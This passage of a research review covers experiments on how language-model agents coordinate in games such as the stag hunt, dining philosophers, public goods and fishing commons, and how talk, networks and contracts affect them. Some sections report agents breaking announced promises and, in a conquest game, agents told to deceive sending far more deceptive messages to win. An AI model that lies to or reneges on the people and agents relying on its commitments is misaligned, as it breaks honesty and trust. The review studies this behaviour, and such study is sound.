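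Talk raised average payoffs in all four games by 0.40 to 1.04 per round because it led agents to settle on A, the action that is best for the pair if both take it. But most of this gain came from stopping Qwen and Granite from alternating. In the stag hunt, Gemma and Falcon already hunted stag about 90% of the time without talk. Talk raised Gemma's payoff only from 4.40 to 4.55 and left Falcon's at about 4.1. The experiment is therefore better evidence that talk can correct erratic play in small models than that it helps agents choose between equilibria.

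Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of messages matters by replaying transcripts of games with talk, changing only the text just before a choice, and reading off the model's probability of choosing each action. They used these probabilities to calculate how likely the agent was to switch actions between rounds. One version used unrelated text, such as "Grass is green." The table shows the change in the chance of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message.

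| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as unrelated | −7.4 | −4.8 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | +8.2 | +0.5 | +10.9 | +6.4 |

Message content clearly mattered for Qwen, although unrelated text had more than half the effect of a real message. The apparent source mattered too, since the reduction shrank to 4.4 points when its partner's exact words were presented as Qwen's own earlier message. For Falcon, a real message had no more effect than unrelated text. In every model, irrelevant remarks from a partner made play less steady than silence did.

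The latest message had almost no effect on Granite, yet talk cut its switching by more than 70 points over whole games. Earlier exchanges may have had a lasting effect, or Granite may have been sticking to what it had said itself. The replayed transcripts also came from games in which talk had already reduced switching, so the latest message had less left to reduce.

The effect of the partner's message depended on the partner's last move. If the partner had just played A, a selfish message made Gemma about 12 points more likely to switch than a friendly one did, but if the partner had just played B, it made Gemma about 24 points less likely to switch.

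### One exchange or several?

Agents that share resources often need to do different things, which is harder to arrange than having them all do the same thing. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this kind of coordination with Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, an agent needs both adjacent forks, which it returns afterwards. At each step it can take the fork on its left or right, release what it holds, or wait. If every agent takes the fork on the same side, they reach a deadlock, in which no forks remain and nobody can eat.

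The table shows how often games ended in deadlock. The first two columns of figures are for agents that acted at the same time, and the last is for agents that took turns and could see which forks were free.

| Model | No messages | One round of messages | Taking turns, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 86.7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
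| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |

Agents that acted simultaneously and at random deadlocked only 13 per cent of the time, less often than any of the models. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 games, so most of the differences between silence and one round of messages could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's increase, from 5 deadlocks in 20 games to 13, is less likely to be. Its actions matched its stated intentions only 29 per cent of the time. Claude and Grok failed even when taking turns, largely because they waited too much.

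A transcript from a three-agent game shows how similar reasoning leads to deadlock. Each GPT-5.2 agent decided that a consistent order would help, and each reached for the fork on its right. Consistent ordering is a standard remedy, but it requires numbering the forks and having every agent take its lower-numbered fork first, which makes one agent reach in the opposite direction from the rest.

Three rounds of discussion eliminated deadlock for Gemini in all 20 games, and five rounds left one deadlock in 20. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the improvement to the extra rounds, but the timing of the messages also changed. In the one-round version, an agent writes its message in the same reply as its action, so its neighbours read the message only after it has acted. In the longer version, agents finish the discussion before anyone acts. A single round of discussion before acting would separate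 the two explanations. (The paper calls the channel a broadcast, but its prompts show each agent only the messages from its two neighbours.)

Even a well-timed exchange of messages may not prevent deadlock. If all five agents announce that they will take the right fork, each learns that the plans clash, but they will still deadlock if they all switch to the left. Another round lets them check whether their revised plans are compatible. However, extra rounds can't help agents that always respond identically to the same messages, unless something sets one apart, such as its name or a chance difference in its wording. The agents can then use that difference to agree on a plan through further discussion. Showing Gemini a record of the last three or five steps didn't help, with deadlock rates of 85 and 90 per cent respectively.

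Larger groups deadlocked less. With ten silent agents, the deadlock rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and 16.7 per cent for Llama, while GPT-5.2 deadlocked 95 per cent of the time in groups of three. One agent that acts differently is enough to prevent deadlock in this game, and a larger group is more likely to include one. In a stag hunt, by contrast, one such agent ruins the outcome for the others.

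A single paragraph of instructions can also break the symmetry without any talk between agents. Gemini agents never deadlocked in 20 games when even-numbered agents were instructed to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Telling agents to sometimes wait before taking a fork also eliminated deadlock, and asking them to predict their neighbours' moves reduced the deadlock rate to 5 per cent.

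Of these remedies, the numbering rule led to the most meals. In 30 steps, groups ate 22 meals under that rule, about 17 after three rounds of discussion, and about 8 when agents sometimes waited. Discussion shared the meals more equally than the numbering rule did, but it needed four to five times as many model calls as a single round of messages. A designer who knows the problem in advance can therefore get more meals from a written rule than from talk.

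### One speaker or two?

In all these experiments, every agent could send messages. Experiments with people suggest that letting everyone talk works better in some games than in others. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had pairs play once a game in which both players wanted to match but each preferred a different outcome. Either neither player could send messages, only one could, or both could for one or three rounds. Talk made equilibrium play significantly more common, and having one speaker worked best.

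Two-way talk can work better than one-way talk when risk is what makes coordination difficult. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication in Coordination Games* that two-way talk reliably produced the best equilibrium in a game where the alternative strategy was less risky, while one-way talk did not. In another game, which added a cooperative strategy, one-way talk helped, but two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures.

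In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) explain the pattern by distinguishing talk that reassures from talk that settles a conflict. They assume that people reason only a few steps and tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. In Aumann's stag hunt, described earlier, a player who expects a silent partner to choose at random hunts rabbits, because the average payoff is 7.5 for rabbits and 4.5 for stag. If that player is the only speaker, they announce "rabbits" and hunt them. If a more sophisticated partner can also speak, the partner says "stag", and the player believes it and hunts stag too.

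Two-way talk also has a drawback in this model. When two of the less sophisticated players meet, each sends a random message and follows the one it hears, so they mismatch half the time. Two-way talk still gives a higher average payoff than one-way talk in this game if these players make up less than two-thirds of the population and everyone else reasons a step or two further.

In the battle of the sexes, two speakers tend to name different favourites. Ellingsen and Östling recount Farrell's analysis of a version in which a match pays 3 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium without talk, each player expects 0.75. If both announce a plan at the same time and follow the plans when they match, each names their favourite 90 per cent of the time and expects 0.975. More rounds of talk raise this towards 1 but never above it. If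 only one player speaks and names their favourite, the players match and receive an average of 2 each.

Language-model agents have had trouble with two-way talk in this game. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick agents exchange one message each before choosing. Newer models have since replaced both. Over ten silent rounds, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With talk, they improved only slightly and matched less often overall than in silence. Llama agents improved a little in silence and got slightly worse with talk. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment with people, by contrast, two-way talk improved on silence.

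The effect varied with language and personality. Buscemi and colleagues ran the games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and prompted each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In the battle of the sexes, talk helped Llama or made no difference in Vietnamese, but often made it do slightly worse in English and Arabic. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk generally helped Llama in English and Arabic and hurt it in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally did slightly worse with talk in all three languages, so the paper's overall conclusion that talk fosters cooperation in the dilemma fits Llama better than GPT-4o. Selfish pairs tended to do worse in both games. Each configuration had only ten runs, and the results for the battle of the sexes were especially variable.

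None of these experiments with language models let only one agent speak. The human results suggest trying one-way communication when agents want to match each other's choices but disagree about which choice to make, although it would favour the agent that speaks.

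## Does it matter which language-model agents hear or see each other?

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, every agent could read the one-word message that each of the others sent, and these messages raised stag hunting from 0 to 96.7 per cent. El Mir and colleagues kept the game but varied which agents could read each other's messages. In their main experiment, each group had one agent from each of the four models that Madmoun and Lahlou used (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), linked by a broadcast network, a ring or a star. Each condition had 20 groups, and each group played five rounds.

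### Telling agents about the network

In the explicit version, the prompt told each agent whose messages it could see. In the silent version, the program withheld the same messages without telling the agents. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag and the average payoff per agent per round.

| Message network | All hunt stag, explicit | Payoff, explicit | All hunt stag, silent | Payoff, silent |
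|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 70% | 7.6 | 100% | 10.0 |
| Ring | 5% | 2.4 | 100% | 10.0 |
| Star | 0% | 2.3 | 80% | 8.4 |

The ring nearly eliminated group cooperation when agents knew about it but did no harm when they didn't, even though each agent missed the same message in both cases. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing information can't explain the collapse. They conjecture that knowing some messages are hidden makes agents suspicious of those they can't hear.

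Such suspicion can be rational. A ring agent that fully trusts the two neighbours it hears should still hunt stag only if it thinks the fourth agent is at least 30 per cent likely to do so, the threshold given earlier for this game. A spoke in the star hears only the hub, so even if it fully trusts the hub, it must think the other two spokes are each at least about 55 per cent likely to hunt stag. But the theory doesn't imply that the agents must fail. Everyone knows the payoffs, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium on any message network, and the network can only affect whether agents expect it.

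The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of telling agents about the network, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The silent version omits the fact that there are four players and the past actions of any agent whose messages are hidden. Only the explicit version includes an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?"

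Leaving out the number of players is probably the most serious of these differences. An agent in the silent ring reads words from two others and has no reason to think that a fourth player exists, so as far as it can tell, it is in a group of three with full communication. The perfect score therefore shows that agents cooperate when they don't notice anything missing, but it doesn't show that they can cope with partial information.

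The broadcast results suggest that telling agents the number of players matters even when no messages are hidden. In a separate baseline, where the prompt gave the number but didn't mention visibility, all four agents hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. Removing the number raised this to 100 per cent. Adding the visibility notice and the question about safety to the baseline prompt lowered it from 77 to 70 per cent. That difference could easily be chance, but the question may have a larger effect when some players really are unseen. El Mir and colleagues didn't test a ring in which agents knew the number of players but got no notice, or one in which they got the notice without the question.

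The results also depended on which models were in the group. In the explicit ring, Llama hunted stag 67 per cent of the time and Qwen 59 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 7 per cent for Mixtral. Since every group contained one of each, all four could hunt stag together in at most 7 per cent of rounds. Two further line-ups, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also cooperated almost perfectly in the silent ring.

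The payoffs of 2.4 and 2.3 are below the 3 that any agent can guarantee itself by hunting hare. In the explicit star, agents hunted stag 24 per cent of the time and never succeeded, so they averaged 76 per cent of 3, or about 2.3. Efficient play would have earned them 4.3 times as much, a ratio above the game's price of anarchy of 10/3. That bound doesn't apply here because the agents were not in equilibrium and did not keep their regret low. On average, each would have gained about 0.7 per round by always hunting hare.

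### A liar in the group

El Mir and colleagues also replaced one or two agents with a program that always outputs "stag" and then hunts hare. Group cooperation requires unanimity, so the 0 per cent success rate they report was certain in advance. The open question is how the other agents respond. With a permanent hare hunter in the group, hare is the best choice whatever the others do, and every agent can get a payoff of 3 by choosing it.

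| Message network | Liars | Other agents hunting stag | Their payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | None | 89% | 8.0 |
| Broadcast | One | 50% | 1.5 |
| Broadcast | Two | 43% | 1.7 |
| Star | One, as a spoke | 28% | 2.2 |
| Star | One, as the hub | 13% | 2.6 |

With one liar on the broadcast network, the other agents chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and still 38 per cent in the fifth. Many kept hunting stag although their written reasoning shows that they had noticed the betrayal. As a result, the honest agents earned half of what they could have.

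When the group includes a liar, cooperating in this game is a mistake, and the agents in the star earned more because they made it less often. El Mir and colleagues nevertheless describe the star as compounding the damage, because it reduces cooperation further. The stag rate in the star was already low without a liar, at 24 per cent, and a lying spoke made no visible difference to it. A lying hub did reduce the rate, presumably because the spokes heard from no one else and soon learned not to trust what the hub told them.

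The models again fell into two groups after the first betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in all 32 games they played as honest agents, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. The switchers averaged 2.42 per round and the others 0.45. GPT-4o's response varied with group size. It always switched in groups of four but did so less than half the time in groups of five and six.

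Switching is sometimes the worse policy for the group. In another condition, the liar hunted hare only half the time. If the other three had always hunted stag, they would have averaged 5 per round, well above the safe 3. Instead, their rate of stag hunting fell from 97 to 48 per cent over the five rounds and they averaged 2.37, while the liar averaged 2.64.

The unanimity rule makes a single bad agent unusually destructive. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested several stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, in groups of five copies where only three had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed. Agents announced their choices in turn. For some agents, the program reversed the choice and wrote a justification for the reversed choice before the next agent spoke. With one such agent in the group, the hunt still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

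With four such agents, the success rate fell to 12 per cent, but most of this drop came from the reversal itself. The agents' original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time. If all five choose stag, reversing three or more choices leaves too few hunters, however well the agents reason. The experiment also doesn't test lying, because the program carried out the same reversed choice that the other agents read. The prompt made cooperation more likely by telling agents that their goal was to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

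### Seeing more of what others did

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) removed messages and varied only which agents could see which others' actions. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small and now outdated model, played 20 rounds of each of six games. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, such as the total in a shared pool. Each observation link also let one agent see another's past actions, but not its payoffs. After the first round, the experimenters added up to 90 links, enough for every agent to see every other. They ran 1,080 20-round episodes, 12 for each combination of game and condition.

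The table compares having no links between agents with having all 90. Each round counts 5 per cent less towards welfare than the one before. In the guessing game, welfare is the negative of the distance from the target. The last column follows from the payoffs.

| Game | Main rule | No links | All 90 links | Efficient play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option | The safe option pays 10 and the unknown one 16 | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,053 |
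| Guessing a sum | Ten numbers must add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Stag pays 20 if all ten hunt it and 0 otherwise; hare pays 12 | 2,082 | 2,408 | 2,566 |
| Public goods | Each token contributed pays 0.5 to every agent | 9,299 | 5,514 | 12,830 |
| Threshold | After 800 tokens in total, the group earns 400 per round | 3,628 | 2,793 | Over 5,400 |
| Bar | The bar pays 10 if at most six go and −2 otherwise; home pays 1 | 192 | 125 | 821 |

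Ilami and Heydari call the first three games aligned, because copying what others do tends to help the group, and the last three misaligned. More observation raised welfare in two of the aligned games and lowered it in all three misaligned ones. It had no clear effect in the third aligned game, the stag hunt, where the agents usually coordinated anyway. With only three games of each kind, a perfect separation between the two kinds would arise by chance one time in 20. Ilami and Heydari had also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs so that information could make a difference.

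In the public goods game, observing each other moved the agents towards the equilibrium, which is bad for the group. Contributing nothing is each agent's best choice in a single round, and welfare would be 2,566 if nobody ever contributed. The figures in the table imply that agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round with no links and about 6 with every link present. As in the Braess experiments, everyone did better when play was further from equilibrium.

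In the bar game, the agents instead have trouble splitting into those who go and those who stay home. If exactly six go, the outcome is efficient and no agent gains by switching, so the price of stability is 1. With full observation, the agents' welfare was slightly below the 128 they would have had if everyone had stayed home every night. The game's worst equilibrium also has a welfare of 128, so these groups, like those in the explicit ring and star, lost more than the price of anarchy allows. The prompt may have contributed by telling agents that going to the bar was usually the better choice.

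In the threshold game, welfare dropped from 3,628 without links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and then fell to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps agents coordinate a joint push over the threshold, and that the second effect roughly offsets the first over part of the range. That is plausible, but each figure averages only 12 runs, and results varied much more between runs at intermediate numbers of links. The overall decline is better established. With all 90 links, the groups earned only 9 per cent more than they would have by never contributing.

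### The imitation equation

Ilami and Heydari explain these results with a standard equation for imitation on a network. If an agent's last action was *a*, its next action is

*ηθ* + *κm* + (1 − *η* − *κ*)*a*.

Here *m* is the average last action of the agents it observes, and *θ* is a target towards which the feedback pulls everyone. The weights *κ* and *η* are the strengths of imitation and feedback. Ilami and Heydari hypothesise that the effect of observation on welfare depends on how fast behaviour spreads and on whether that behaviour is good for the group.

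The agents' choices confirm that they imitate one another. In the public goods game, when the agents that an agent could see had contributed one token more on average, its next contribution was about 0.38 tokens higher than it would otherwise have been. Agents it couldn't see had almost no effect. Imitation also appeared in four other games, most strongly in the stag hunt. In the bar game, agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen, which makes sense if they expect a crowd to return.

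The speed of spreading depends on the network's spectral gap, a number computed from the table of who observes whom. If agents only copied the average of those they see, the most persistent difference between them would shrink by roughly a fraction *g* each round, where *g* is the spectral gap. That difference would halve in little more than one round with a gap of 0.44, and in about ten rounds with a gap of 0.07.

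Taken literally, however, the equation implies that the network can't change where the group ends up. If all agents play *θ*, the average they see is also *θ* and none of them moves. As long as feedback has any effect, every network leads to this outcome, and the spectral gap affects only how quickly the agents become alike. The equation is therefore useful for describing copying but can't by itself explain a lasting loss of welfare. Ilami and Heydari call it a caricature and treat it as a source of hypotheses.

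### Hubs and clusters

Ilami and Heydari tested whether the shape of the network matters by comparing four networks with 40 links each. One had hubs, one had the same number of links for every agent, one was well mixed, and one was two tight clusters joined by a bridge. The shape made little or no difference in the aligned games. The table shows welfare in the other games.

| Network | Spectral gap | Public goods | Threshold | Bar |
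|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 0.34 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Equal links | 0.44 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Well mixed | 0.40 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Two clusters | 0.07 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The two-cluster network did worst in all three games, 13 to 33 per cent below the best network. In the public goods game, it did about as badly as random networks with 70 links. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a bottleneck, which should help by slowing the spread of harmful behaviour. Ilami and Heydari argue that free-riding becomes established within each cluster, where agents see almost everyone else in the cluster, and that the bridge between clusters lets through too little outside influence to correct it.

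That explanation fits the public goods game best. In the threshold and bar games, the network with equal links did almost as badly as the two clusters, even though it has the largest spectral gap. The better networks in those games were the two in which some agents had many more links than others. The networks with hubs did best in all three games, despite having only the third-largest gap. But with only four networks, many properties will match the ranking by chance, and Ilami and Heydari decline to attribute it to any single one.

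They also present the two-cluster result as reversing a finding from evolutionary game theory that clusters protect cooperators. That theory concerns networks in which agents play only against their neighbours, so cooperators in a cluster benefit one another and avoid most free-riders. Here the pool is divided among all ten agents, regardless of who observes whom, so contributions from a cluster also benefit free-riders outside it, and clustering can't protect contributors in the same way.

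When neighbours do determine payoffs, the evidence is mixed. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reports that in earlier research on rings, cooperation took hold whenever the ratio of its benefit to its cost exceeded the number of neighbours, but that language-model agents did not follow this pattern. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) had agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on networks of more than 600. People cooperated at similar rates on a regular lattice and on a network with hubs (37 and 41 per cent), and so did Llama 4 agents (29 and 31 per cent). *NetworkGames* (2025) found that small-world networks, in which a few shortcuts connect distant agents, made cooperation less stable among agents with assigned personalities.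 Ilami and Heydari's advice to keep an observation network well mixed may therefore not apply to the network on which agents act.

### Do other models react in the same way?

Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated on the strongest current models, and related studies give reasons to expect different results. The clearest counterexample is a public goods game, also with ten agents, in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). After each round, some groups saw only the average contribution, while others saw each agent's contribution. In the reference condition, when agents saw only the average, contributions as a share of their wealth fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Showing individual contributions offset this decline almost completely.

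An agent in Hu and colleagues' game got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed, compared with 0.5 in Ilami and Heydari's game, so free-riding was more tempting. But the models were larger (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), and each agent had to predict the others' contributions before choosing its own. Each condition had only three runs. The study doesn't show which difference mattered, but it does show that observing other agents doesn't always spread free-riding in a public goods game. Ilami and Heydari also note that copying could spread contributing as well as free-riding.

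Newer models may also copy less. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six agents started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, they risked losing whatever they had kept. Every agent saw all past contributions. In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk.

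Huynh and colleagues then placed one agent with five programs that never contributed. The agent could not reach the target alone, so it would have given nothing after the first round if it were either self-interested or imitating the others, but no model consistently did so. If agents respond this weakly to what they see, adding or moving observation links should change welfare less than it did for Qwen2.5 7B. Such agents also can't protect themselves from free-riders.

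Even for small models, averaging is a rough approximation at best. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 7B, changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view. If the models were averaging, their new confidence would fall between their old confidence and the other agent's. Across 73,080 exchanges, it often moved past the other agent's confidence or away from it.

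In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the network explained almost none of the variation in the final outcome. Each model's own drift and the wording of messages mattered far more, and for four of the eight models, populations became confident of false claims whatever the network. This departs less from classical theory than the paper's title suggests, because connectivity in that theory mainly predicts how fast a group agrees. The agents in the experiment also stated beliefs to one another rather than choosing actions in a game with payoffs.

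### Conventions and hubs

The shape of the network can matter even when agents' interests are fully aligned, if they interact only with their neighbours. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents repeatedly tried to pick the same letter as a neighbour. Each agent had three neighbours, but the eight networks differed in how clustered or centralised they were. More rival conventions persisted in the more clustered or centralised networks. A longer memory made those networks settle into this divided state sooner, but made the decentralised ones settle more slowly.

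These groups can get stuck because an agent surrounded by others who choose "M" does well by choosing "M", whatever agents elsewhere choose. But in Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, success required all ten agents, so a cluster couldn't settle on a convention of its own.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied a similar game with two words and up to 100,000 agents. They used tables of how likely GPT-4o and three other models were to choose each word after a given history, instead of calling a model for every choice. The sparsest networks took up to 12 times as long to agree as fully connected ones. The network rarely changed which word won, but for two of GPT-4o's word pairs, the sparse networks settled on the word that lost in the fully connected network.

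Passaro and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention. On a network with large hubs, the median was 3 per cent of the population when the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links. For most of the models, a convention was easier to overturn on a sparse network than on a fully connected one, so a test in which every agent can meet every other may make a group look more secure than it is.

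## Can talk or binding agreements solve social dilemmas among language-model agents?

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, if an agent announced "stag" and expected the others to play stag too, it was in the agent's interest to play stag. In a single round of a social dilemma, however, a promise to cooperate helps only if agents keep promises even when breaking them would bring a higher payoff. Otherwise, the incentives have to be changed by something like further rounds, a delegated mediator or a contract.

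### How often agents break promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games for three to five agents. In three of the games, an agent chooses between two actions: whether to volunteer for a burdensome task, whether to order the expensive dish when the table splits the bill, or whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. In the other three, it picks a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to catch or how many tokens to contribute. The model read the rules, its own announcement and a summary of the other agents' announcements, then chose its action in private. On average, the models did not take the action they had announced in 56.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

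Shi and colleagues sort these deviations into four kinds by comparing the result with what would have happened if everyone had done what they announced. They measure the group's outcome differently in each game, for example by whether the fish stock survives, rather than by the sum of payoffs. The last column shows how often the models chose each kind of deviation when it was available.

| Kind of deviation | Agent's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate when available |
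|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better | 19.3% |

In one case, three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. The model announces that it will catch 2, and the others announce 4 each. If all three kept their word, they would catch ten and destroy the lake. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and earns 1, which is a win-win deviation. If it catches none, it also saves the lake but earns nothing, so the deviation is altruistic. If it catches 3 or more, the lake collapses just as it would if the model kept its promise, and Shi and colleagues don't count this as any of the four kinds.

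The labels also depend on everyone else keeping their word. Suppose all three agents announce 2. Each sees that the others plan to catch 4 in total, so it could catch 5 without pushing the group over the limit, and doing so would be labelled win-win. If all three caught 5, the total of 15 would exceed the limit and they would get nothing, whereas honesty would have given them 2 each. Shi and colleagues tested one agent at a time, so no group faced this outcome.

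Selfish deviations are easier to interpret. In the public goods game, each token an agent contributes returns at most half a token to it, so contributing less always benefits the agent and hurts the group. Each model answered every question five times. Based on its most common answer to each, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke just over half, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

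The experimenters, not the models, chose the announcements. This gave every model the same opportunities to deviate, but it makes the overall deviation rate hard to interpret as dishonesty. An agent that ignored its announcement would deviate half the time in the two-action games and five times in six in the others, for an average of 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly that rate, and only Gemini 3 Flash exceeded it. A second model reviewed the agents' explanations for 20,428 deviations and found that about half never mentioned the announcement. This looks more like agents optimising their payoffs and ignoring a line in the prompt than like deliberate deceit, although their explanations may leave out part of their reasoning.

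Shi and colleagues expect that models that break promises assigned to them would also break promises they make themselves, but the evidence is mixed. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares. Entering a square required giving up a chip of its colour, and each player started with chips of mostly one colour. Players could agree to supply chips for some of each other's moves, but could later refuse and keep a chip worth 5 points.

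Across six models, players failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to honour 1 per cent and Qwen3-30B 94 per cent, although Qwen3-30B was the model that stuck most closely to its assigned announcements in Shi and colleagues' games. Some of these failures happened because the player had run out of chips, and the two sets of games are very different. Still, the results suggest that how an agent treats promises assigned to it is a poor guide to how it treats promises it makes itself.

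### Promises in longer games

Talk can help more when agents meet again, since they can respond to a broken promise. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what everyone caught and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons.

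Most of the 15 models, all since replaced, exhausted the resource almost immediately. An agent in a group that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons, a sixth of what was possible. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs, and its agents averaged 66 tons. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22 per cent.

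The discussion may have helped partly by letting agents work out how much they could safely take. When asked to choose a catch alone, even the best models picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Survival lengthened by four months on average when an added sentence told agents how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Agreements were vulnerable to outsiders. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3 per cent.

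*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied private deals in a conquest game similar to *Risk*. Four players each try to capture two secretly assigned regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players can promise one another troops or peace, but nothing enforces the deals. Agents drawn from six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, kept about 70 per cent of their agreements, and people kept about 65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

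An agent won 22.2 per cent of games when it could negotiate and 12.3 per cent when the experimenters barred it from negotiating. Telling it to deceive opponents when necessary raised its share of wins to 32.7 per cent. The share of negotiations in which it sent a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent, while the share of agreements it kept fell only from 71 to 62 per cent. Only one player can win each game, so when one agent wins more often, the others win less often. The experiment shows that talk helps the agent that uses it, and that lying can help it further, but it doesn't show whether talk makes a group better off.

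### Four ways to change the incentives

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mechanisms that can make cooperation benefit even an agent that cares only about its own points. The six models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Each agent was told to maximise its own points. The models played every possible match-up, three times each, in four dilemmas.

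| Game | Rules | Each gets if all defect | Each gets if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | As in the first section | 1 | 2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two agents name a number from 2 to 5 and get that number if they match. Otherwise, the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Trust | One agent can invest 4 more with a partner, who quadruples all investments and either splits the proceeds or keeps them | 4 | 10 |
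| Public goods | Three agents each keep 1 or contribute it to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally | 1 | 1.5 |

Under repetition, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and each sees what happened in the last three rounds. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If they keep cooperating, each gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. An agent that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever the chance of another round is 1/2 or more.

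*Reputation.* Agents get new partners every round, but each sees its partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, which can reveal whether the partner defected unprovoked or to punish someone who had defected before.

*Delegated mediation.* The mediator from the first section, which cooperates for both agents if both delegate and defects for a lone delegator, turns the prisoner's dilemma into this game, with Row's payoff first:

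| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is always better for Row than cooperating directly. It is never worse than defecting, and it is better if Column delegates too. An agent can therefore delegate without trusting the other agent to do the same, as long as it trusts the mediator.

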